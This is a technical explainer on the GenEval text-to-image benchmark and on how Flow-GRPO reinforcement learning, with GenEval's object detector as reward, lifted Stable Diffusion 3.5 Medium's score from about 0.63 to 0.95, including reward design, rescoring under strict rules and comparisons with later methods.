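# GenEval score gains from reinforcement learning of image generators: what the rise from about 0.6 to above 0.9 shows

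## What does a GenEval score measure?

GenEval is an automatic test for text-to-image models, which make pictures from written descriptions called prompts. The model being tested makes pictures from 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", and a program checks each picture for the objects, numbers, colours and positions in its prompt. The GenEval score is the share of pictures that pass, averaged over six kinds of prompt, and runs from 0 to 1. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) presented the test as a way to compare finished models, and the best model it tested scored 0.61.

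Since 2025, researchers have also used the checking program to train models. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies one such case, in which a training method called Flow-GRPO raised an image generator's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 using a training signal based on GenEval's own detector.

### From random noise to a picture

The generator in that case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), is a flow-matching model. It starts from an array of random numbers, which is pure noise, and changes the array in small steps until it has become a picture. At each step a neural network takes in the current array, the time and the prompt, and puts out a velocity: how fast each number in the array should change, and in which direction. By convention time runs from $t = 1$ (noise) down to $t = 0$ (picture). With $x_t$ for the array at time $t$, $c$ for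 the prompt and $v_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, the path obeys

$$dx_t = v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\,dt.$$

A computer approximates this path by moving the array a short way along the velocity, computing a new velocity there, and moving again. Zhang and Liu used 25 such steps for most of their pictures.

Training blends a real, captioned picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from the blend and the caption. Following these predictions back from fresh noise produces a new picture that resembles training pictures with similar captions.

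In the plain form of sampling, only the initial noise is random, and a number called the seed determines it, so the same weights, prompt and seed always give the same picture. Changing the seed changes the picture, often including its layout, so a model usually succeeds on a prompt for some seeds and fails for others. For example, SD3.5-M produced an acceptable image for "a white sandwich" on 28% of the seeds that Zhang and Liu tried. A GenEval score estimates the average of these success rates over many prompts.

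Reinforcement learning trains a model directly to raise a success rate. The model draws several pictures, and a scoring program gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

### Six skills, 553 prompts

Ghosh and colleagues built every prompt from a template with slots for objects, numbers, colours and positions. Each template tests one skill.

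| Skill | Prompts | Example | What the picture must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | "a photo of a bench" | The object |
| Two objects | 99 | "a photo of a book and a laptop" | Both objects |
| Counting | 80 | "a photo of four handbags" | Exactly that number of the object |
| Colours | 94 | "a photo of a red bicycle" | The object in that colour |
| Position | 100 | "a photo of a dog right of a tie" | Both objects, in that arrangement |
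| Attribute binding | 100 | "a photo of a black kite and a green bear" | Both objects, each in its own colour |

The object names come from the 80 classes of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. GenEval uses these classes because it checks images with an object detector, and most of the best detectors are trained on MS COCO. Ghosh and colleagues changed a few ambiguous names, such as "mouse", which became "computer mouse". Numbers are two, three or four, and positions are left of, right of, above or below. The ten colours are Berlin and Kay's eleven basic colour terms without grey, which was dropped because grey objects tend to look nearly black or nearly white. The colour prompts also leave out "person".

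A program filled the slots at random and removed duplicates, but it did not check whether the scenes were likely or the English correct. The official list therefore includes "a hair drier below an elephant" and "four benchs". A baseline in the 2023 paper shows that such scenes are rare in photographs. Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, for the closest match to each prompt instead of generating a picture. The retrieved pictures scored 0.89 on single objects, 0.03 on position and 0.00 on attribute binding. The search may explain some of the low scores, because it ranks images by a similarity measure that is itself weak on positions. Still, a generator that does well on position and attribute binding has to combine things it has seldom seen together.

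The templates differ in how many prompts they can produce. Eighty object classes and three numbers allow 240 counting prompts, and the test uses a third of them. Two different objects and four positions allow 80 × 79 × 4 = 25,280 position prompts, of which the test uses 100.

### From picture to verdict

The model under test generates four pictures for each prompt, 2,212 in all. Ghosh and colleagues chose four because commercial services such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney offered users four pictures per prompt at the time. An object detector, a neural network called Mask2Former trained on MS COCO, then processes every picture. For each object, the detector returns a class label, a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a mask that marks its pixels, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

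The official rule turns these detections into a yes or a no. An object counts as present if its confidence exceeds 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold rises to 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many doubtful boxes when several objects of one kind stand together, and the number of remaining boxes must equal the number in the prompt. On the other five skills surplus objects do no harm: three books and two laptops satisfy "a photo of a book and a laptop". (Zhang and Liu also apply a strict rule, which demands exactly the requested number of each object on every skill.)

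The detector identifies objects but not their colours, so the program uses a second network for colour. It crops the image to the object's bounding box, paints everything outside the object's mask grey, and passes the result to CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and texts to vectors in a common space, with pictures close to fitting captions. For each of the ten colours, the program averages the vectors of three phrases, such as "a photo of a red bicycle" and "a photo of a red object". It then assigns the object the colour whose average vector has the highest cosine similarity to the crop's vector. Painting out the background matters most for attribute binding, where the crop would otherwise include the second object's colour.

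Position is a matter of geometry. Let object A have its centre at $(x_A, y_A)$ and a box of width $w_A$ and height $h_A$, and likewise for B, with $y$ growing downwards as is usual for images. Then

- B is right of A if $x_B > x_A + c(w_A + w_B)$, and left of A if $x_B < x_A - c(w_A + w_B)$;
- B is below A if $y_B > y_A + c(h_A + h_B)$, and above A if $y_B < y_A - c(h_A + h_B)$,

with $c = 0.1$. Earlier detector-based tests used the centres alone. One of them came from Gokhale, Palangi, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation*, who scored models on 25,280 sentences about left, right, above and below. Ghosh and colleagues added the margin because models often draw two objects overlapping or merged, and people who look at such a picture do not see either object as being to one side of the other.

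The prompt "a photo of a dog right of a tie" shows why GenEval's position check has a margin. SD3.5-M draws a dog wearing a tie on most seeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector finds a dog at confidence 0.98 in a box 300 pixels wide, centred 256 pixels from the left edge, and a tie at confidence 0.85 in a box 40 pixels wide, centred at 240. Both confidences exceed 0.3, so both objects count as present. The dog's centre is 16 pixels to the right of the tie's, which would pass a test on centres alone. GenEval's margin is 0.1 × (300 + 40) = 34 pixels, so the picture fails. Suppose another seed gives a dog 200 pixels wide, centred at 370, and a tie 50 pixels wide hanging on a wall, centred at 110. The distance is 260 pixels and the margin is 25, so the picture passes. A second tie detected with less confidence would not change the result, because the position check uses the most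 confident detections. In Zhang and Liu's actual run, the detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures for this prompt, but none had the requested arrangement.

A verdict also depends on MS COCO's object classes. Given the prompt "a purple bear", SD3.5-M draws a purple toy. MS COCO has separate classes for bears and teddy bears, and the detector labels the toy "teddy bear". The pictures then fail because the detector finds no bear, although a person might well accept them. When Zhang and Liu scored the same pictures against "teddy bear", all of them passed.

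### From verdicts to a score

The program averages the verdicts within each skill and then averages the six results:

$$\text{GenEval score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{6}\frac{\text{pictures judged correct for skill } s}{\text{all pictures for skill } s}.$$

Each skill therefore carries the same weight regardless of how many prompts it has, and one counting image affects the overall score slightly more than one position image. Changing the random seeds shifts the overall score by 0.01 to 0.02, so smaller differences between two models mean little.

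A model's average can conceal large differences between tasks. IF-XL, a 2023 model from DeepFloyd, had the highest overall score in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. Its 0.61 was the average of 0.97 on single objects, 0.81 on colours, 0.74 on two objects, 0.66 on counting, 0.35 on attribute binding and 0.13 on position. Position and attribute binding accounted for about two thirds of its shortfall from a perfect score.

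High scores leave less room for such unevenness. A model with IF-XL's 0.13 on position could score at most 0.86 overall, even if all its pictures for the other skills passed, and a model can reach 0.95 only if it scores at least 0.70 on every skill. So a score of 0.95 shows that the detector accepts most of the model's pictures on every skill, including the two that the models of 2023 mostly failed.

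### Why a detector?

Before GenEval, researchers mostly relied on measures that give one number for overall quality or fit to the prompt. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones and does not use the prompt. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the whole picture and the prompt. It works for any prompt and needs no detector.

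Ghosh and colleagues objected that a CLIPScore similarity of, say, 0.36 doesn't show what is wrong with a picture. GenEval records a reason for each failure (a missing object, a wrong count, a wrong colour). From such records, the team found that IF-XL tends to put the first-named object on the left whatever the prompt, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swaps the colours of two objects. They also found CLIPScore less accurate on compositions. It agreed with human annotators slightly more than GenEval did on single objects and colours, but less on the other four skills, by 22 percentage points on counting. It also gave IF-XL and Stable Diffusion XL nearly equal scores, 36.5 and 36.7, while GenEval and its sub-scores show a clear gap (0.61 against 0.55).

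GenEval's reliance on an object detector makes it a narrow test. The detector can count people but not the fingers on their hands. It works less well on clip art and other drawings because it was trained on photographs, and a hole in an object can mislead the colour check. The official scoring rule also ignores beauty, realism and variety, so an ugly picture of a red bicycle gets the same result as a good one.

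### Why the scorer became a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a judgment on every picture the model draws in training, and people are too slow and expensive to judge them all. Ghosh and colleagues paid about 3,600 US dollars to have crowdworkers annotate 1,200 pictures five times each, or about three dollars a picture. The published Flow-GRPO configuration scores 1,152 pictures in each round of training. At that price, one round would cost almost as much as the whole study, and training takes many rounds.

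GenEval's program scores images without human raters. Ghosh and colleagues also published a script that samples new prompts from the benchmark's templates, each with a machine-readable record of what the picture must contain. A training team can therefore produce thousands of prompts and score the resulting images automatically. Because the program checks objects, colours and positions separately, it is also easy to give partial credit.

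GenEval's official rule uses exact arithmetic, but it operates on the output of two neural networks, and both make mistakes. Its verdicts are therefore less certain than those of a checker in mathematics or programming, which can establish that an answer is right. In 2023 the verdicts agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, while annotators agreed with each other on 88%. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators, describes the benchmark as affected by drift since then, meaning that its verdicts fit newer models' pictures less well.

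When GenEval was used only to measure models, the detector's mistakes were mostly noise, because nothing in a model's training favoured pictures that exploit them. Training on the detector's verdicts makes a picture more probable whenever the detector passes it, whether the dog really is to the right of the tie or the detector has erred. A higher score after such training can therefore have several causes. The model may have learned arrangements it could not draw before, or it may now get right on nearly every seed what it used to get right on only a few. It may also have adapted to GenEval's six templates and 80 object names, or to the kind of picture this detector parses easily. More than one of these can be true of the same model.

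## How does Flow-GRPO train a model on detector verdicts?

Flow-GRPO adapts a reinforcement learning method for language models to flow-matching image generators. In one round of training, the model draws 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, and GenEval's detector scores all 1,152. The program then compares each picture's score with the average for its prompt. It updates the weights to make the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and those that led to below-average pictures less likely.

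Liu, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), who presented the method in *Flow-GRPO*, had to solve two problems. A flow-matching model takes its steps without randomness, so no step has a probability that training could raise. It also needs many steps per picture, so generating pictures for training takes a lot of compute.

### Noise in every step

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. In Flow-GRPO, an action is one denoising step, which turns the array at time $t$ into a slightly less noisy one. The usual update, a policy gradient, changes the probabilities of such actions. SD3.5-M's ordinary sampler has no such probabilities to change, because the same array always leads to the same next array.

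One could in principle use the probability of the finished picture instead, since the starting noise is random, but it is hard to compute. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that the flow defines this probability only implicitly, and that computing it often means differentiating through the whole chain of steps or settling for an approximation.

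Flow-GRPO makes the steps themselves random. It replaces the sampling equation with a stochastic one,

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. Both equations have the same marginal distributions. In other words, if one ran each sampler many times and stopped at some time $t$, the two collections of arrays would have the same distribution, although single runs differ. The same holds for the finished pictures.

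The added term keeps the distributions equal by removing old noise as new noise comes in. For a training blend $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ with velocity $x_1 - x_0$, $x_t + (1-t)(x_1 - x_0) = x_1$, which is the noise. The expression in round brackets is therefore the network's estimate of the noise in the array. Because time runs from 1 down to 0, $dt$ is negative, and the term subtracts some of that estimated noise. Over a short step of length $\Delta$, this lowers the noise's variance by about $\sigma_t^2\Delta$ and the random term adds $\sigma_t^2\Delta$ back, so the amount of noise stays on schedule while its pattern changes.

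On a computer, the step from $t$ to $t-\Delta$ becomes

$$x_{t-\Delta} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mu_\theta = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}},$$

with $\varepsilon$ an array of independent standard normal numbers. The constant $a$ is the noise level, and the released models use $a = 0.7$. Halfway through the process, at $t = 0.5$, $\sigma_t$ is then 0.7. If the process had ten equal steps, each number in the array would receive a random shift with a standard deviation of $0.7\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.22$ at that point, while the noise already in the array has a standard deviation of 0.5. (At $t = 1$ the formula for $\sigma_t$ divides by zero, so an implementation has to cap the noise in the first step.)

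The noise must be strong enough for each step to explore beyond the model's usual path, but weak enough for a sampler that takes few steps to remove it from the array. If too much remains, the detector is given broken images. The best noise level can differ between models, and Liu and colleagues advise users to adjust it when training a new one.

Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and spread, so its probability density has a simple formula. The network controls only the mean. Zhang and Liu contrast this with language models, which compute their own probabilities and can learn to spread their guesses more widely where that helps. A flow model under Flow-GRPO has a fixed amount of noise, so it cannot widen its search on a prompt where every sample fails.

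### Twenty-four pictures per prompt

A reward of 0.6 may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the update needs a baseline for each prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is commonly used with a second network, the critic, that estimates the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Flow-GRPO adapts, needs no critic and compares each sample with others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ pictures with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of picture $i$ is

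$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage marks a picture as better than its group's average, and a negative one marks it as worse.

The model learns nothing from a group whose 24 pictures all receive the same reward, because every advantage is zero and the released program drops those pictures before the update. Groups must therefore be large enough to include a correct picture even when the model rarely produces one. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ pictures contains no correct picture with probability $(1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.02$, that is 62% for a group of 24 and 85% for a group of eight. Liu and colleagues settled on 48 groups of 24 by experiment.

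### From advantages to new weights

The program computes one advantage per picture but updates the network on individual steps. For each step it divides the probability density of that step under the current weights by the density under the weights that drew the picture:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t, c)}.$$

Training then maximises the average, over all pictures and steps, of

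$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where the function "clip" replaces any value outside the given range with the nearer limit.

Before the first update, every ratio is 1. The first term grows when the mean $\mu_\theta$ moves towards the array that the random draw produced if the picture's advantage is positive, or away from it if the advantage is negative. So if a random shift helped put the dog to the right of the tie, the network learns to include a similar shift in the mean.

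Clipping limits how far the model can shift on one batch of pictures. Once a step's ratio passes the limit in the direction the advantage favours, its term becomes flat and the step stops contributing to the gradient. The released configuration sets $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 and makes two updates per round. Clipping acts only on the second update, because during the first the weights are still the ones that generated the pictures, so the ratios are 1.

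The band is so narrow that even rounding errors matter. Liu and colleagues recommend fp16 over bf16, because this more precise 16-bit format brings the densities computed in training closer to those computed when the images were generated. They also use the same batch size in both phases, because SD3's outputs vary slightly with batch size.

The Flow-GRPO team later found a flaw in the clipping. The ratios average less than 1, most noticeably in the low-noise steps near the end, so the upper limit does not properly restrain steps with a positive advantage. In the team's text-rendering experiments, the training reward then kept rising while image quality fell. The team's correction rescales the ratios and rebalances the steps.

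Another weakness is that Flow-GRPO gives every step of a picture the same advantage. If an early step places the dog to the right, a late step that only changes its fur gets equal credit. Much of this misplaced credit cancels out over many pictures, but it makes individual updates noisier. *SuperFlow* (2025) argues that the misplaced credit also biases learning, and objects to using the same group size for every prompt. Its alternative scores 1.7% to 16.0% higher than Flow-GRPO across several image tasks.

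### The price of moving away from the base model

The last part of the objective is the KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from the base model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two Gaussians with the same spread it depends only on the distance between their means, so the program can compute it exactly at each step:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2 \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

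Here "ref" marks the base model. The penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.04. Training without it gives similar scores but less varied pictures.

Training leaves the original weights of SD3.5-M unchanged and adjusts only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices whose products are added to the weights of the network's attention layers. The base model's velocity is therefore easy to obtain by running the network without the adapter.

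Substituting the formula for $\sigma_t$ with $a = 0.7$ reduces the factor in front of the squared velocity difference to about $1.58\,\Delta\,(1-t)/t$. The penalty for the same change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The reward's influence on the velocity also grows towards the end, but by the same arithmetic only ninefold. Since a generator mostly settles the layout of a picture in the early, noisy steps, the penalty restricts changes to fine detail more than it restricts moving objects.

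### Ten steps in training, forty at test

Flow-GRPO uses ten denoising steps to generate each training picture and forty when it tests the model. One round of training therefore takes 11,520 steps, instead of the 46,080 it would need at forty steps per picture. The training objective covers nine of the ten steps used for each picture.

A ten-step picture is worse than a forty-step one because longer steps follow the path less accurately and leave fewer later steps to remove the noise added along the way. This has a limited effect on training, since all pictures in a group are made with the same number of steps and the advantages depend only on how they compare with each other. Detection also requires only a recognisable dog and tie, not realistic fur.

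The update also changes the network, not the sampler. The network responds smoothly to the time $t$, so a correction learned at ten points in time largely carries over to the times between them. This fits Zhang and Liu's test of the trained model on 200 prompts with the ordinary deterministic sampler, where it scored 0.91 under the strict rule with both 25 and 40 steps. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the step count used in training or on the added noise.

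Liu and colleagues later reduced the work further with a variant called Flow-GRPO-Fast. It follows the deterministic path to a randomly chosen point, adds noise there to branch into a group of pictures, and finishes each picture deterministically. Training then covers only the one or two noisy steps. In tests that used PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward, the version with two noisy steps did better than the original method after the same number of training rounds, and the version with one did slightly worse.

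Liu and colleagues also dropped classifier-free guidance from training and testing. With guidance, the model computes each velocity twice, with and without the prompt, and multiplies the difference by 4.5 in the released configuration. Dropping guidance saves one of the two computations, and Liu and colleagues say reinforcement learning in effect builds guidance into the weights.

### Partial credit

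GenEval's verdict on a picture is yes or no, but Flow-GRPO's reward has levels in between. For counting prompts the paper defines it as

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number that the detector finds. Three handbags instead of four earn 0.75. For colour and position prompts, the paper gives part of the reward for the right objects and the rest if their colour or position is also right.

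The released code splits a prompt into clauses and averages the credit for each, as Zhang and Liu describe. A requested object earns credit by the counting formula. A colour clause earns the fraction of the requested objects that have the right colour. A picture of a blue bicycle scores 0.5 on "a photo of a red bicycle" because it earns full credit for the bicycle and none for the colour. On "a photo of a black kite and a green bear", a picture with both objects but only one correct colour scores 0.75.

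Extra objects also lower the reward. If the prompt asks for one tie, two ties score the same as none, and three score −1 for that clause. An image gets the full reward of 1 only if it passes the strict rule, so Flow-GRPO trains on a harder test than the official one used for its published scores.

Position prompts have the following levels. The last column gives the share of SD3.5-M's pictures at each level before training. These shares come from Zhang and Liu's run, which used 32 pictures for each of the 100 official position prompts.

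| Reward | What the detector finds | Share before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both objects once, arranged as asked | 15.7% |
| 0.75 | Both objects once, in another arrangement | 24.3% |
| 1/3 | One object missing or doubled | 38.3% |
| 0 or less | Two or more counting errors | 21.7% |

The value 0.75 comes from a quirk in the code. The two objects each earn a credit of 1, and a correct arrangement adds a third. For a wrong arrangement, the program records a 0 and then a 1, so the average is 3/4 instead of the 2/3 expected from three clauses. Correcting the arrangement therefore raises the average by 0.25 instead of 0.33.

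### A worked example

For example, suppose the model generates a group of only eight pictures, to keep the arithmetic short, for the prompt "a photo of a dog right of a tie". One picture shows the dog to the right of the tie, three show both objects in the wrong arrangement, three have one object missing or doubled, and one has neither object. The mean reward is 4.25/8 = 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the correct picture's advantage is (1 − 0.53)/0.31 = +1.52.

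Now suppose the correct picture had also had the wrong arrangement. The mean would fall to 0.50 and the standard deviation to 0.27. The table gives the advantages for both groups.

| Reward | Pictures, one correct | Advantage | Pictures, none correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.52 | 0 | – |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.71 | 4 | +0.93 |
| 1/3 | 3 | −0.64 | 3 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.72 | 1 | −1.85 |

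In the group with no correct picture, all four pictures that show both objects get the same advantage, whether the dog is wearing the tie or standing to the left of it. The update makes the model more likely to draw a dog and a tie, but it contains no information about where to put them. It also makes these wrong layouts more likely, because they scored higher than the pictures with a missing object.

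When one picture in the group is correct, it gets the largest advantage, but the wrong arrangements still have positive advantages. These turn negative once the group's average reward passes 0.75. For example, in a group with five correct pictures and three wrong arrangements, each correct picture has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. For any one prompt, then, training first favours pictures with both objects and only later penalises a wrong arrangement.

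Zhang and Liu checked how often hard prompts give the model nothing to learn from. SD3.5-M failed all 32 attempts on 47 of GenEval's 553 prompts. On 45 of these, its failures received at least two different rewards, so groups for such prompts would usually still change the weights. When the prompt is about position, however, the model can learn only about the objects from these groups, so if it later gets the arrangement right, it must have learned that from other prompts.

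### How the code scales the advantages

The worked example divides by the group's own standard deviation, as the formula for $A_i$ does, but the released configuration apparently does not. Zhang and Liu list it as computing advantages with a mean for each prompt but a global scale, presumably the standard deviation of the rewards across all groups in the round.

This makes little difference for the group of eight. SD3.5-M's rewards on position prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.34 if we count everything below zero as zero. Dividing by that standard deviation gives the correct picture an advantage of +1.36 instead of +1.52.

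The choice between each group's own standard deviation and a common scale matters more when the pictures in a group have nearly equal rewards. If the group's own standard deviation is used, a correct picture gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the other seven pictures show neither object or show both in the wrong arrangement. With a common scale of 0.34, it gets +2.57 in the first group and +0.64 in the second.

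A global scale therefore gives less weight to the arrangement when the pictures differ only in that, but it also prevents small differences within a group from causing large updates. The effect should weaken during training, because rewards across the round become more alike as more pictures earn the full reward. The standard deviation then shrinks, and the remaining differences count for more.

### Other ways to use the scores

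A team could also train on scored pictures with simpler methods that need no stochastic sampler. The same group of eight illustrates three common ones.

Supervised fine-tuning could train the model on the one correct picture as if it were a captioned photograph, but the model would learn nothing from the other seven. If a group had no correct picture, the model would learn to copy a wrong arrangement unless the team discarded the group.

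Reward-weighted regression trains on all eight pictures and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. If the weights are proportional to $e^r$, the correct picture gets 19% of the total weight and the worst picture gets 7%, so the model still learns to imitate the worst picture, but less strongly. Flow-GRPO instead gives that picture a negative advantage, which trains the model to be less likely to produce it.

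Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of pictures, such as the best and the worst, by raising the probability of the better one relative to the other, measured against the base model. The model also learns what to avoid from the worst picture, but this single pair leaves out the six pictures ranked in between.

Supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and DPO can each train on a fixed collection of pictures from the base model or on new ones the model generates as it improves. Flow-GRPO always uses the second approach, called online training. Liu and colleagues' code includes fixed and online versions of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the paper's comparison on the GenEval task, Flow-GRPO scored higher than all three methods.

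That ranking comes from Flow-GRPO's developers, and each alternative has settings that affect its performance, such as how steeply the weights rise with the reward. The ranking is good evidence that Flow-GRPO suits this task but weaker evidence about why, because Flow-GRPO differs from the alternatives in several ways at once. It learns from every picture in a group, pushes the model away from the bad ones, and assigns credit to individual denoising steps.

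## How large are the gains, and can the reported numbers be compared?

Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The score is the share of pictures that the detector accepts, with every skill weighted equally. Zhang and Liu later scored the public checkpoint themselves and got 0.94, so a gain of about 0.3 is well established. Small differences between methods are much less certain. Two later methods have reported scores of 0.97, but Flow-GRPO's own score varies from 0.92 to 0.95 across papers.

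### The gain by skill

The first two columns below are the scores published in *Flow-GRPO*, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Skill | Before | After | Gain | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 24% |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 40% |
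| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 18% |

The GenEval score is the average of six skill scores. The six gains add up to 1.88, for an average gain of 0.31, which matches the published rise of 0.32 apart from rounding. Position accounts for 0.75 of the 1.88, or 40%. The average of the other five skills rises from 0.72 to 0.94.

Position gained the most partly because it had the most room to improve. Training removed 99% of its failures, but it also removed all of the few single-object failures, 95% of two-object failures and 90% of counting failures. It removed only 71% of attribute-binding failures and 58% of colour failures. These two skills depend on GenEval's colour check and account for three quarters of the remaining failures.

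The weak skills also got more training. About 41% of the training prompts are about position, 29% counting, 18% attribute binding, 6% colours and 6% two objects, with none for single objects. These percentages are close to each skill's share of the gain. This doesn't prove that the extra prompts caused the extra gain, because Liu and colleagues chose the mix based on where the base model was weak. But a different mix might have produced a similar average with different strengths.

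### Comparison with general-purpose models

*Flow-GRPO* compares its score of 0.95 with those of models that were not trained on this reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o has 0.84, SANA-1.5 has 0.81, Janus-Pro-7B has 0.80 and FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, has 0.66. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.87 for Qwen-Image, higher than any of these four.

The most informative comparison is with SD3.5 Large, the bigger model in the same family, which scores 0.71 on GenEval. Moving from the medium to the large model adds 0.08, while reinforcement learning on the medium model, using the detector's outputs as the reward, adds 0.32, four times as much.

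The lead over GPT-4o is harder to interpret. The trained model is ahead by 0.24 on position, 0.25 on attribute binding and 0.10 on counting, while the two tie on colours at 0.92. But it was trained on thousands of prompts from GenEval's own templates, with GenEval's detector scoring its images. GPT-4o had no such training, and some of its failures may be pictures that a person would accept. The comparison shows that a fairly small open model can outscore a leading general one on a narrow test by training for it, but not which of the two is the better image generator.

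The other models' scores also come from earlier papers, which each used their own settings. These differences matter a lot for gaps of 0.02 but little for a gap of 0.11.

### Scoring the public checkpoint again

Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures for each of the 553 official prompts, eight times as many as the standard test requires. The pictures were 512 × 512 pixels, made with 25 denoising steps and a guidance strength of 4.5. They scored the same pictures under both the official rule and the strict rule.

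| Skill | Official, before | Official, after | Strict, before | Strict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Attribute binding | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| GenEval score | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

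Under the official rule, the overall scores differ from the published ones by at most 0.02. The position task again accounts for about 40% of the gain. The largest difference is in the base model's counting score, which is 0.50 in the original paper and 0.55 here. The standard test uses only 320 counting pictures, so a model with a true rate of 0.50 could score 0.05 higher or lower by chance.

The strict rule gives lower scores because it rejects pictures with extra copies of the requested objects. Such pictures make up 13% of the base model's output and under 3% of the trained model's. The effect is largest on the two-object task, where the base model's score falls from 0.78 to 0.50, which means that more than a third of its pictures that pass the official check contain an extra book, laptop or other requested object. Counting scores don't change, because the official rule already requires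 the exact number on that task.

The measured gain is therefore larger under the strict rule, 0.39 instead of 0.29. Flow-GRPO's reward penalises extra objects, and the model learned to leave them out, but the official score doesn't count that improvement. The gain is also more even across tasks under the strict rule, with the two-object task accounting for 19% of it and the position task for 33%.

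Which rule is better depends on the purpose. For "a photo of a bench", the official rule accepts a second bench in the background, which hardly makes the picture wrong, but the strict rule would suit someone who wants exactly one bench. A comparison has to use the same rule for both scores. The strict 0.92 and the published 0.95 describe the same model. Comparing the official 0.65 from before training with the strict 0.92 from afterwards would give a smaller gain than using either rule throughout.

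Zhang and Liu also used 200 of the prompts to check whether their sampling settings affected the result. Increasing the number of steps from 25 to 40 raised the base model's strict score from 0.50 to 0.52, as did increasing the resolution from 512 × 512 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Under the official rule, each change moved the score by about 0.01. They did not test the trained model at the higher resolution.

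This work confirms the score of one set of weights but doesn't show how much the score would vary if someone repeated the training.

### Scores from later methods

Several teams have since changed the training method, the base model or both. The first five rows of the table show reported scores for methods that start from SD3.5-M, collected in a survey by Nahim and colleagues. The DiffusionNFT and PromptRL rows come from *PromptRL*. The last two rows come from *UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the *PromptRL* team. A dash marks a value missing from the source tables.

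| Method | Base model | Before | After | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.95 | 5,600 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.97 | 3,800 |
| AWM | SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.95 | – |
| GRPO-Guard | SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1,860 |
| SuperFlow | SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1,846 |
| DiffusionNFT | – | – | 0.88 | – |
| PromptRL, original prompts | FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.94 | – |
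| PromptRL, rewritten prompts | FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.97 | – |
| UniRL-Zero | The team's own model | 0.69 | 0.80 | – |
| UniRL-Zero with reasoning | The team's own model | 0.69 | 0.85 | – |

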